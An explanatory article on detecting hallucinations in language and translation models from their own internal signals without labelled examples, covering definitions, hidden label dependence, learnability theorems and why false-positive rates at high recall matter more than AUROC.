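# Detecting hallucinations from a model's own internal signals without labelled examples, and the false alarms that remain

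## Hallucinations, and what a detector can read inside the model

A hallucination is output from a generative model that is false about the world or not supported by the model's source. It usually reads as smoothly as correct output, so a reader who cannot check it may struggle to spot it. Hallucination detectors try to flag it automatically. Some use only quantities that the model already computes while generating its output, and need no examples that people have labelled as hallucinated or correct. Researchers have built such detectors for machine translation and for large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots. These detectors can catch most hallucinations, but when they do, they usually flag many correct outputs as well.

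### Unfaithful and non-factual output

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), early work in language processing used the word for output that was unfaithful to a given source, and its use spread to false statements about the world with the rise of LLMs. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They favour a similar definition, under which a model that answers "I don't know" does not hallucinate. When they re-evaluated existing detectors, they found that these flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. A detector may therefore do better on a test set that counts hesitation as hallucination than on one that does not.

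Unfaithful output departs from a text the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article said the agency approved it in 2019. In translation, the most extreme case is a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. Non-factual output conflicts with facts about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The capital is Riyadh, but no document in the prompt said so, and the model could rely only on what it had learned in training.

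A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful but factually correct, while a faithful summary of a mistaken article is false. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, goes further and treats low factuality as a separate problem from hallucination.

A detector that catches unfaithful output may not catch wrong answers from memory, because the evidence is different. Output is unfaithful when a text the model was given doesn't support it, so a detector can compare the two or measure how much the model drew on the text. When the model answers from memory, there is no such text. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, tested detectors on questions about popular subjects, first with a passage that agreed with what the model had presumably learned in training, then with no passage. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher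 than a randomly chosen correct output; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LettuceDetect, a separate model trained to check answers against a passage, fell from 0.97 to 0.31, so without a passage it tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Their own detector, which uses the generating model's internal state and was trained on labelled examples of unfaithful output, fell from 0.96 to 0.69, so part of what it had learned carried over. Both detectors learned from labels, and there is no obvious reason why a detector without labels would transfer better to answers from memory.

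### How a model produces one token

LLMs and modern translation systems use the transformer, a neural network design that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation. The example below applies it to the prompt "The capital of Saudi Arabia is".

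The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the token's first hidden state. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it.

Every layer begins with attention, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text. A layer has several attention heads. For the position where the model is about to write, each head gives every position so far, including the current one, a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The head computes these weights by comparing the hidden state at the current position with the hidden state at each of these positions. It then transforms the hidden states, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to the current hidden state. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Saudi" and "Arabia" and so carry information about the country to the last position. Many translation systems also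 have cross-attention, which similarly assigns weights to the words of the source sentence at each step of the translation.

A detector can record these weights. Lookback Lens, a method reviewed in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), computes the ratio between each head's attention to the given context and its attention to the tokens already generated. Storing every weight takes a lot of space, because the number of weights grows with the length of the text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 weights for every position it can attend to, or about a million for a token with a thousand tokens before it. Detectors therefore tend to keep a summary. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) averages the cross-attention heads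 of the last layer and discards the rest. Attention weights are also an imperfect record of influence because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute little.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its result to the hidden state. The hidden state after a layer is thus the hidden state before it plus what the attention heads and the feed-forward network added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the hidden state is the only channel through which the model's parts pass information across layers and positions. Whatever the earlier layers have computed about Saudi Arabia has to go through it to affect the next word, which is the main reason to look for signs of error there.

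Hidden states have a fixed size per token, however long the text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Storing the output of every layer takes 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 megabytes for a 500-token answer at two bytes per number. Storing only one layer takes about 4 megabytes, so storage is a minor problem. Interpretation is harder, because nothing marks which of the 4,096 numbers, or which combination of them, relates to error.

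After the last layer, the model turns the last hidden state into one score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, "Riyadh" might get 0.6, "Jeddah" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 combined. The system either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

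The probability of the chosen token is the least demanding signal, with one number per token. Detectors commonly average its logarithm over the whole output. Another option is the entropy of the distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Computing the entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but a detector only needs to store the result.

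### A score and a threshold

A detector needs a rule for turning these quantities into a decision. In Guerreiro and colleagues' formulation, it consists of a scoring function *s*, which turns the recorded signals for an input *x* into a single number, and a threshold *τ*. The detector flags the output if *s*(*x*) > *τ* and lets it pass otherwise.

Suppose a detector scores each answer by the negative natural logarithm of the answer token's probability and flags scores above 1. If the model draws the wrong answer, "Jeddah", with probability 0.3, the score is 1.20 and the detector flags it. The correct answer, "Riyadh", has probability 0.6 and scores 0.51, so it passes. But the detector would flag "Riyadh" if the model gave it only 0.3 because it had put the rest on other correct ways to continue, such as "the city of Riyadh". The detector would also miss the error if the model gave "Jeddah"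 a probability of 0.9, since the score would be 0.11.

Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises the false positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the detector flags. AUROC measures how well the score ranks outputs across all thresholds, so it does not give the false positive rate or the share of hallucinations caught at the threshold a user chooses.

### Internal and external detectors

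An external detector relies on a second model or an outside source of facts. Guerreiro and colleagues use two for comparison. CometKiwi estimates translation quality. It has more than 565 million parameters and was trained on over a million human quality judgements. LaBSE, trained on more than 20 billion sentences, represents the source and the translation as vectors and measures how similar they are. A live translation service that uses such a model has to host it and run it on every output.

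An internal detector uses the attention weights, hidden states or token probabilities of the model generating the text. The model already computes these, so there is no second model to run. Some detectors can work before the model answers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, that estimates from the prompt alone how likely the model is to answer wrongly. This probe needs training labels, but such an early warning could let a system decline to answer or look something up before the user sees any text.

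Some internal detectors, though not all, have the further advantage of needing no annotated examples. Hallucinations are rare in good translation systems, so annotators must read many sound translations to find a few. Guerreiro and colleagues knew of only one dataset with human annotations of hallucinations that a translation model had produced naturally. It contains 3,415 translations from German into English.

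Internal detectors are useful mainly because they are convenient and can take less computation. LaBSE, an external model, was still the most accurate detector overall in the comparison by Guerreiro and colleagues. Some internal detectors also need the model to answer the same question several times. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that these consistently took more computation than methods that reuse the signals of a single answer.

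*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case. Its method passes a finished text through a second "observer" model and applies a probe to the observer's hidden states. This is the same technique an internal detector uses, but it requires running a second model, whose hidden states don't record what happened in the generator. The signals would be fully internal if the generator re-read its own output.

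The main limitation is access. Li and colleagues distinguish detectors that need only the output text, those that need token probabilities, and those that need hidden states or attention. People who use a commercial model through its programming interface get the text and perhaps some probabilities, so only developers and users of models with published weights can run detectors that need hidden states or attention. The names for these levels vary, which can confuse comparisons. Li and colleagues call methods based on token probabilities "gray-box", while *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts them as "black box".

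### The argument for detection without labels

The case that an internal detector can work without labelled examples rests on three premises:

1. Hallucinations leave a trace in the model's internal signals.
2. Correct outputs lack that trace.
3. A detector can read the trace, and apply a threshold to it, without labels.

For translation, Guerreiro and colleagues give a reason to expect hallucinations to leave a trace that correct outputs lack. The source text does not support a hallucinated translation, so the model's attention to that text may differ statistically from its attention during a good translation. For wrong answers from memory, the usual argument is that a model that has not learned a fact is uncertain, so it should spread its probability over several candidate answers.

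Uncertainty-based methods often miss wrong answers to which the model assigns high confidence, as Alansari and Luqman note in their survey. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) separates out errors that come from wrong knowledge and observes that these can stay confident and consistent from one answer to the next. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that token probabilities barely distinguished hallucinated from well-supported responses, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents. The figure depends on the set-up. Ridder and colleagues obtained 0.65, still a weak signal, for individual tokens on the question-answering part of RAGTruth using perplexity, which is computed from the same probabilities. *PARALLAX* concludes that detectors should use the hidden states instead.

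A detector misses any hallucinations that leave no trace inside the model, and it raises false alarms when correct outputs carry the same trace as hallucinations. No threshold on that score can remove these false alarms without also letting the matching hallucinations through. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, every detached translation might show abnormal attention to the source, while a fair number of good translations show it too. A detector built on that pattern would catch nearly every detached translation, but its false alarms would make it frustrating to use.

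Experiments with labels can establish that a trace exists, but they don't test the third premise. Ridder and colleagues used a label for every token to separate hallucinated from supported tokens in the middle-layer hidden states of an unmodified Llama-2-7B, an open model, with an AUROC of 0.79. Those hidden states therefore contain some information about which tokens are hallucinated. Someone without labels would still have to find the relevant pattern among thousands of numbers and choose a threshold. If a probe trained on labels succeeds and a label-free detector fails on the same hidden states, the information is present but the label-free method has failed to extract it.

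## What "without labels" means, and what can be learned without examples of error

Whether a detector can find a trace of hallucination without labels depends partly on what counts as a label. An unsupervised detector is usually one whose builders used no human labels. That definition leaves open what they used instead, and detectors differ a good deal on this:

- Some use nothing beyond the output under test and the signals recorded with it. Average token log-probability works this way. So does Wass-to-Unif, a translation detector by Guerreiro and colleagues, which measures how far the attention to the source words departs from an even spread.
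- Some also use a reference set of good outputs and flag whatever looks unlike them, as Wass-to-Data, a companion method, does.
- Some use a large set of unlabelled outputs, good and bad mixed together, and look for structure in it. HaloScope, a detector for LLMs, starts from such a mixture.
- Some learn from pseudo-labels, which an automatic rule assigns in place of a person. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) combines substring matching, semantic similarity and the verdict of an LLM judge to label answers, then trains probes on hidden states to predict those labels. The trained probe needs none of these aids. MIND and IRIS, two other detectors for LLMs, also generate their training labels automatically.
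- Some learn from human labels. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained simple probes this way on RAGTruth, whose answers human annotators had checked.

Under the usual definition, a detector is supervised only if it is trained on human labels, but many unsupervised detectors still depend on human judgement at some point.

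### Where human judgement enters unnoticed

Guerreiro and colleagues call their method fully unsupervised, and nobody labelled hallucinations to build it. But Wass-to-Data needs a set of good translations, which they picked with COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations that compares each translation with a human reference. Collecting this set takes little work where COMET works well, but would be harder for a language with few ratings or reference translations.

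A threshold can also depend on earlier annotation. One version of their detector uses Wass-to-Unif first and turns to Wass-to-Data only if the first score is below a threshold. They set that threshold between the 98th and 100th percentile of the scores of held-out good translations, in line with hallucination rates from earlier studies. Measuring those rates required someone to identify hallucinations. A builder can still set the false positive rate using only good translations, since a threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 1% of similar ones. Measuring the share of hallucinations caught requires labelled hallucinations.

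Pseudo-labels depend on human judgement in other ways. Substring matching needs a correct answer to match against, and developers usually train an LLM judge with human feedback. The labels also contain errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which targets made-up names, dates and citations, acknowledges that its automatic annotation adds noise to both the training and evaluation data. If the same rule labels both, the evaluation counts a probe as correct when it reproduces the rule's mistakes.

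Labels matter most when builders use them to choose a detector's settings. ReDeEP, a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, combines a measure of how much the model attends to the documents with a measure of how much its feed-forward networks change the hidden states. Computing these measures needs no labels, but builders tune the detector's settings for each dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama-3 8B on two sets of document-based answers, Dolly and RAGTruth. On Dolly, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly but 0.50, no better than chance, with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, settings from Dolly lowered the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72. Recall alone would have hidden the failure on Dolly, because the threshold was so low that ReDeEP caught 87% of the hallucinations with either group of settings. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning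 on one dataset and testing on another, even for unsupervised methods.

Choosing a layer can have a similar effect. Suppose a label-free score is no better than chance at any of a model's 32 layers, and a builder tests each layer on the same 100 labelled answers, half of them hallucinations. The AUROCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers behaved independently, the best would reach about 0.62 by luck. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so the real effect would be smaller, but reporting the best layer's result on those same answers would still make a useless detector look slightly informative. Testing the chosen layer on fresh answers removes this bias, but labels would still have helped to build the detector.

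### The sign problem

Even a clear pattern in the signals may not show which outputs are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a developer computes one number from the hidden states of each answer. The numbers form two distinct groups, 70 low and 30 high. The numbers alone don't show which group contains the hallucinations, and the groups may differ in something else, such as answer length.

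Treating the smaller group as the hallucinated one relies on the model being right most of the time, but the base rate, the share of all outputs that are hallucinations, varies widely. In RAGTruth, according to Dubanowska and colleagues, annotators found hallucinations in 22% of Llama-3 8B's summaries but in 88% of the texts it wrote from structured data. If the two groups matched the labels perfectly on the structured-data task, a builder who flagged the smaller group would flag every correct output and miss every hallucination.

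The same ambiguity affects AUROC. Suppose five correct answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two hallucinations score 1.5 and 2.5. The hallucination scores higher in three of the ten possible pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.3. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses every pair and raises the AUROC to 0.7. Choosing the better sign requires labels, because nobody can tell from the seven scores alone whether hallucinations tend to score high or low.

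Many detectors avoid the problem by fixing in advance whether a high or low score signals an error. Developers who use token probabilities assume that low probabilities are suspicious, and those who use a reference set assume the same of unfamiliar outputs. ReDeEP's scoring is based on the assumption that answers are more reliable when the model attends more to the documents. Such assumptions can fail. On RAGTruth's structured-data task, ReDeEP's AUROC for Llama-2 7B was 0.40, so reversing the score would have raised it to 0.60.

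Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a formal version of the sign problem. A learner receives pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair is positive, but not which one. Any labelling therefore fits the pairs as well as its opposite does. One labelled item resolves this ambiguity for all pairs linked to it by shared items. Given the pairs {a, b} and {b, c}, for example, a and c must have the same label and b the other, so one label settles all three. A separate pair {d, e} needs its own label.

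Background knowledge can replace some of these labels. If the learner knows that exactly one item in the domain is negative, it can infer from the pair {a, b} that every other item is positive. A hallucination detector usually starts with less information than this learner, because it has no pairs of outputs known to differ in truth value.

When the signal is noisy, one label isn't enough, but the number needed is still small. Suppose 70% of the answers in one group are hallucinations and 30% in the other. Labelling one randomly chosen answer would give the wrong direction 30% of the time, while a majority vote over 25 labelled answers would do so less than 2% of the time. Labelling 25 answers is little work for most builders, but a detector that relies on those labels is no longer label-free.

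### Learning from true statements alone

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether any algorithm could detect hallucinations after training only on correct statements. This setup is like giving a detector a reference set of good outputs, except that the set keeps growing and contains no mistakes.

They model detection as a game between a learner, which plays the part of the detector, and an adversary. The game has a countable domain of statements and a countable collection of "languages". A language here is just a set of statements, the ones that are true in some possible world. The game runs as follows:

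1. The adversary picks the true language *K* from the collection and a set *G* of statements that the LLM produces. The LLM hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. The learner knows the collection but not which language is *K*.
2. At each step the adversary shows the learner one statement from *K*. The adversary chooses the order, but every statement in *K* must appear eventually.
3. The learner may check whether the LLM produces certain statements, as long as it checks finitely many per step. It then guesses whether the LLM hallucinates.

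The learner succeeds "in the limit" if every guess it makes after some finite number of steps is right. It does not have to identify that point. A collection allows detection in the limit if a single learner succeeds for every *K* in it, every *G* and every order of presentation.

In their example, the statements are the positive whole numbers, and the language *L<sub>i</sub>* contains the multiples of *i*. Suppose *K* is *L*<sub>2</sub>, the even numbers. An LLM that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even. An LLM that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. A learner that has seen only 12, 24 and 36 can't yet rule out that *K* is the multiples of 3, in which case the second LLM would not be hallucinating.

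The learner can work out *K* for this collection by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number seen so far, because the smallest number in *L<sub>i</sub>* is *i*, which must appear eventually. A detector therefore exists by Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, although they remark that none does.

Working out *K* from examples is the problem of language identification, which E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. The theorem is that a collection allows hallucination detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification in the limit. The proof converts an algorithm for either task into an algorithm for the other.

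Suppose an identification algorithm exists. At step *t*, the detector takes the algorithm's current guess for *K* and checks the first *t* statements of the domain. It reports a hallucination if the LLM produces any of these statements that are outside the guessed language. The guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and the growing list eventually includes any false statement the LLM produces.

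Now suppose instead that a detector exists. At step *t*, the identification algorithm considers the first *t* languages in the collection and discards any that lack a true statement seen so far. This eventually removes each wrong language, except those that contain all of *K* plus statements outside it, which true statements alone can't rule out. To remove those, the algorithm runs the detector on each remaining language as if that language were the LLM's output. The detector eventually reports hallucination for any language with statements outside *K*. The algorithm picks the earliest language in the collection that passes both tests, which is eventually *K*.

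Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a collection allows identification exactly when every language in it has a "tell-tale", a finite set of that language's statements that no strictly smaller language in the collection also contains. For the multiples of *i*, the number *i* alone is a tell-tale, since any *L<sub>j</sub>* that contains *i* also contains every multiple of *i*. Few collections meet the condition, so Karbasi and colleagues consider their theorem a largely negative result.

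Detection fails, for example, when the collection consists of the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers except that one. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) analyses how an adversary can exploit collections of this kind. The same strategy defeats a hallucination detector. Suppose the LLM produces every integer, and the adversary lists the integers but holds back 7. The detector must eventually report a hallucination, because it cannot tell whether 7 is false or is true but hasn't appeared yet. The adversary then reveals 7 and holds back an integer it hasn't shown yet, say 50, until the detector reports a hallucination again. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the LLM never hallucinated, yet the detector never stops raising false alarms.

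Labelled errors make detection in the limit possible for every countable collection. In a second version of the game, the adversary goes through the whole domain and labels each statement true or false. The learner reports a hallucination as soon as any statement the LLM produces has been labelled false. If the LLM produces a false statement, the adversary labels it within finitely many steps, so the learner eventually detects the hallucination.

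Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert-labelled errors are essential for hallucination detectors. Their proof is a weak basis for that advice, because the learner in it only memorises. It recognises an error only after someone has labelled that exact statement, and the proof needs a label for every statement in the domain. A practical detector has a few thousand labels and must generalise to statements nobody has checked. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are needed and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

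### How far the theorems apply to real detectors

The learner in this game receives only statements, with no access to attention weights, token probabilities or hidden states. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen a negative result, because if detection fails with clean training data and unlimited computing power, it should also fail without them. That argument doesn't cover the exclusion of internal signals, since access to them could make a real detector's task easier. The researchers allow for this in their informal statement of the result, where they call detection from correct examples "typically impossible without additional assumptions or signals".

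Later theory confirms that extra signals can help. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe work by Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) in which the learner also sees traces of a machine's computation as it accepts statements of the true language. With these traces, identification becomes possible across the Chomsky hierarchy, a standard ranking of formal languages by complexity. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) surveys this line of work and notes that side information about a computation can restore learnability where inputs and outputs alone are insufficient. However, these traces are much better evidence than an LLM's hidden states, because they come from a machine that correctly decides what belongs to the language rather than from the system whose errors are in question.

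Karpowicz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that no internal signal can certify factual truth in the worst case. The paper calls the theorem a boundary result, which still allows internal signals to be predictive on average. One reason for the limit is that facts can change after training. If a country moves its capital, the model's answer and hidden states stay the same, but the answer becomes false. Karpowicz adds that a system can sometimes certify whether given evidence supports an answer, which is separate from whether the answer is true.

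The adversary's control over the order of examples seems less important. Karbasi and colleagues expect that techniques from earlier work would extend their results to randomly drawn examples. A bigger gap is that the game has no error rates. Karbasi and colleagues suggest an easier task, detecting whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen level.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) adds error rates to the related theory of generation, where an algorithm must produce new true statements. It allows infinitely many errors as long as the share of wrong steps is at most *β* in the limit. Some collections that no algorithm can generate with finitely many errors become possible even at *β* = 0, where errors continue but grow ever rarer. For every *β* above 0, an algorithm can generate some collection at that rate but at no lower one. These gains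 occur only for uncountable collections, and the proofs do not address detection.

The learner in this game also has to judge the LLM as a whole. One false statement among infinitely many makes the LLM a hallucinator, and every current LLM would meet that test. Users want to know which outputs are wrong, and in the same game a simple rule is enough to judge each statement. The learner flags a statement until it appears among the true statements, and passes it from then on. Because every true statement eventually appears and no false one does, each judgement is right in the limit, for any collection and without any labelled errors. However, the rule also shows that a detector can be right in the limit and still, at every step, raise a false alarm on every true statement it has not yet seen.

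## False positive rate at high recall, and why it decides whether a detector is usable

A detector that is correct in the limit may still raise false alarms at every step, so evaluating a practical detector requires counting its errors at a given threshold.

### Error rates from a list of scores

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, four of which are hallucinations. The table lists the answers from most to least suspicious. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold just below that row's score, so the detector flags that answer and all those above it.

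| Score | Answer | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | hallucinated | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | hallucinated | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | correct | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.70 | hallucinated | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.60 | correct | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.50 | correct | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | hallucinated | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.30 | correct | 100% | 67% | 50% |
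| 0.20 | correct | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.10 | correct | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. In the row for 0.70, it has flagged three of the four hallucinations, a recall of 75%, and one of the six correct answers, a false positive rate (FPR) of 17%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, which is also three of four here.

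The ROC curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold falls. For these ten answers, it reaches 50% recall before the first false alarm and 100% recall at an FPR of 50%. AUROC is the area under this curve, which *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, computes as the integral of recall over FPR. The area here is 0.83 because the hallucination scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer.

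Recall depends only on the hallucinations and FPR only on the correct outputs, so neither changes if one group grows while its mix of scores stays the same, but precision does. If every correct answer in the table appeared ten times, recall, FPR and AUROC would stay the same, but the three false alarms at a threshold just below 0.40 would become 30, and precision would fall from 57% to 12%.

### Fixing recall first

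When a missed hallucination could do serious harm, the builder first decides what share of hallucinations the detector has to catch. They lower the threshold until the detector catches that share, then measure the false alarms. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that interpret medical images. It suggests a threshold that gives 80% recall, because an unnecessary flag is better than a missed hallucination where a clinician reviews the flagged responses.

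Guerreiro and colleagues report the FPR at 90% recall, which papers often write as FPR@90TPR. In the ten-answer example, 90% recall requires catching all four hallucinations, so the FPR is 50%. This figure assumes a well-chosen threshold, and a builder without labelled hallucinations might choose a worse one.

FPR means little unless the recall is stated with it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check citations for fabricated or wrong details. The simplest tool, which only looks up each paper's digital identifier, had the lowest FPR, 4.3%, but caught only 22% of the bad citations. Claude Opus 4.7, an LLM, caught 91% at an FPR of 15%. If 2% of citations were bad, the two would have similar precision, 9% and 11%, although the LLM would catch about four times as many bad citations.

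Some users should consider false alarms before recall. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger argue that whether a conference can use a citation checker depends on its false positive rate, because a person has to check every flag and reviewers have limited time. They would put recall first where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, or where later human review can handle the extra flags.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how the system handles flagged answers. A person who checks the answer can dismiss the flag, but a system that withholds every flagged answer loses a correct one with every false alarm. At an FPR of 48%, it would withhold almost half of its correct answers, however often the model hallucinated.

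### From false positive rate to precision

For a person checking flags, precision determines how much of the work is wasted. It depends on recall, FPR and the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all outputs that the detector correctly flags as hallucinations. The denominator is the share it flags in total, including false alarms.

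Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are hallucinations. That makes 100 hallucinations and 9,900 correct outputs. At 90% recall, the detector catches 90 hallucinations, and the FPR determines the rest:

| FPR at 90% recall | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4,752 | 4,842 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 189 | 48% |

Guerreiro and colleagues' best attention-based detector had an FPR of about 48% in translation. At that rate, someone would have to check about 54 flagged outputs to find one hallucination, which is worthwhile only if finding it justifies that much work. At an FPR of 5%, they would have to check six or seven. For half of all flags to be correct, the FPR has to be about 0.9%, slightly below the base rate of hallucinations.

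The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged output is a hallucination are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of recall to FPR. With 90% recall and 48% FPR, a flag raises the odds by a factor of 1.9, from 1 to 99 to 1.9 to 99. With the same recall and 5% FPR, the factor is 18. This ratio ranks detectors in the same order at every base rate, but the base rate still determines whether the best one is precise enough to use.

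*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on real peer reviews. Two experts read 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and found 20 that made claims unsupported by the paper, a base rate of 1.7%. An LLM trained on artificial examples of such errors flagged all 20, along with 252 sound reviews, giving an FPR of 22% and a precision of 7%. It still reduced the reading from 1,161 reviews to 272, which might be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise read them all. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 with only three false alarms. These recalls are uncertain because the test included only 20 faulty reviews. A detector that finds all 20 could plausibly have a true recall as low as 83%.

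### How common hallucinations are

Base rates differ widely between tasks. The rate was low in the peer reviews, although human reviewers rather than models made those errors. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites earlier work by Spracklen and colleagues, who measured how often 16 LLMs, all from 2023 or 2024, invented software package names when writing code. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

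Studies that judge whole answers tend to find higher rates. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three commercial tools on questions about supplied documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers, with rates of 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 annotated exchanges from real chats. The chats date from April to August 2023, so current models may do better. The rate itself is also somewhat uncertain because the three annotators agreed only moderately on which answers counted. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), coding assistants hallucinated on an average of 58.3% of questions, but each assistant answered only 15.

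The formula turns each of these rates into a precision for two hypothetical detectors, both with 90% recall:

| Setting | Base rate | Precision at 5% FPR | Precision at 48% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews by people | 1.7% | 24% | 3% |
| Package names, commercial models | 5.2% | 50% | 9% |
| Package names, open-source models | 21.7% | 83% | 34% |
| Questions about documents | 30% | 89% | 45% |
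| Chats from 2023 | 31.4% | 89% | 46% |
| Coding questions | 58.3% | 96% | 72% |

The weaker detector is only a small improvement over flagging every answer, even where a high base rate makes its precision look respectable. On the document questions, flagging every answer would give 30% precision, and the weaker detector raises that to 45%. It still flags almost half of the correct answers.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one output. If each sentence had a 2% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the base rate would be 2% for a detector that scores sentences, but 33% for one that scores 20-sentence answers and counts any hallucination. Real errors are less evenly spread, which would make this gap smaller. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, answers with any hallucination typically had several.

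### Why AUROC is not enough

A detector whose AUROC seems high can still raise many false alarms at 90% recall. Yet benchmarks often rank detectors by AUROC, and Li and colleagues use it as the main measure in OpenHalDet.

A simple model shows how many to expect. Assume that the scores of correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of hallucinations follow the same distribution shifted up by *d*. The difference between a random hallucination's score and a random correct output's score then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

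AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. To catch 90% of hallucinations, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations below their mean, at *d* − 1.28. The FPR is the share of correct outputs above that point:

FPR at 90% recall = 1 − Φ(*d* − 1.28)

An AUROC of 0.87, for example, corresponds to *d* = 1.59. This puts the threshold at 0.31, and 38% of correct outputs score above it. The table gives the same calculation for other values. Its figures are all calculated from the normal assumption, not measured.

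| AUROC | FPR at 90% recall | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 54% | 1.7% |
| 0.87 | 38% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 5.8% |
| 0.98 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.995 | 1% | 50% |

An FPR of 5% therefore requires an AUROC of about 0.98, and 1% requires about 0.995. Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 is a large gain on a benchmark, but someone checking flags at a 1% base rate would barely notice it.

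The normal model fits at least one set of published results well. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over, but the same statistics apply. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to give 80% recall. The normal model predicts 7.3%. A stronger detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, reached 23.8% precision, but it caught only 68% of the attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%. A threshold chosen on one set of data may therefore miss its target recall on another.

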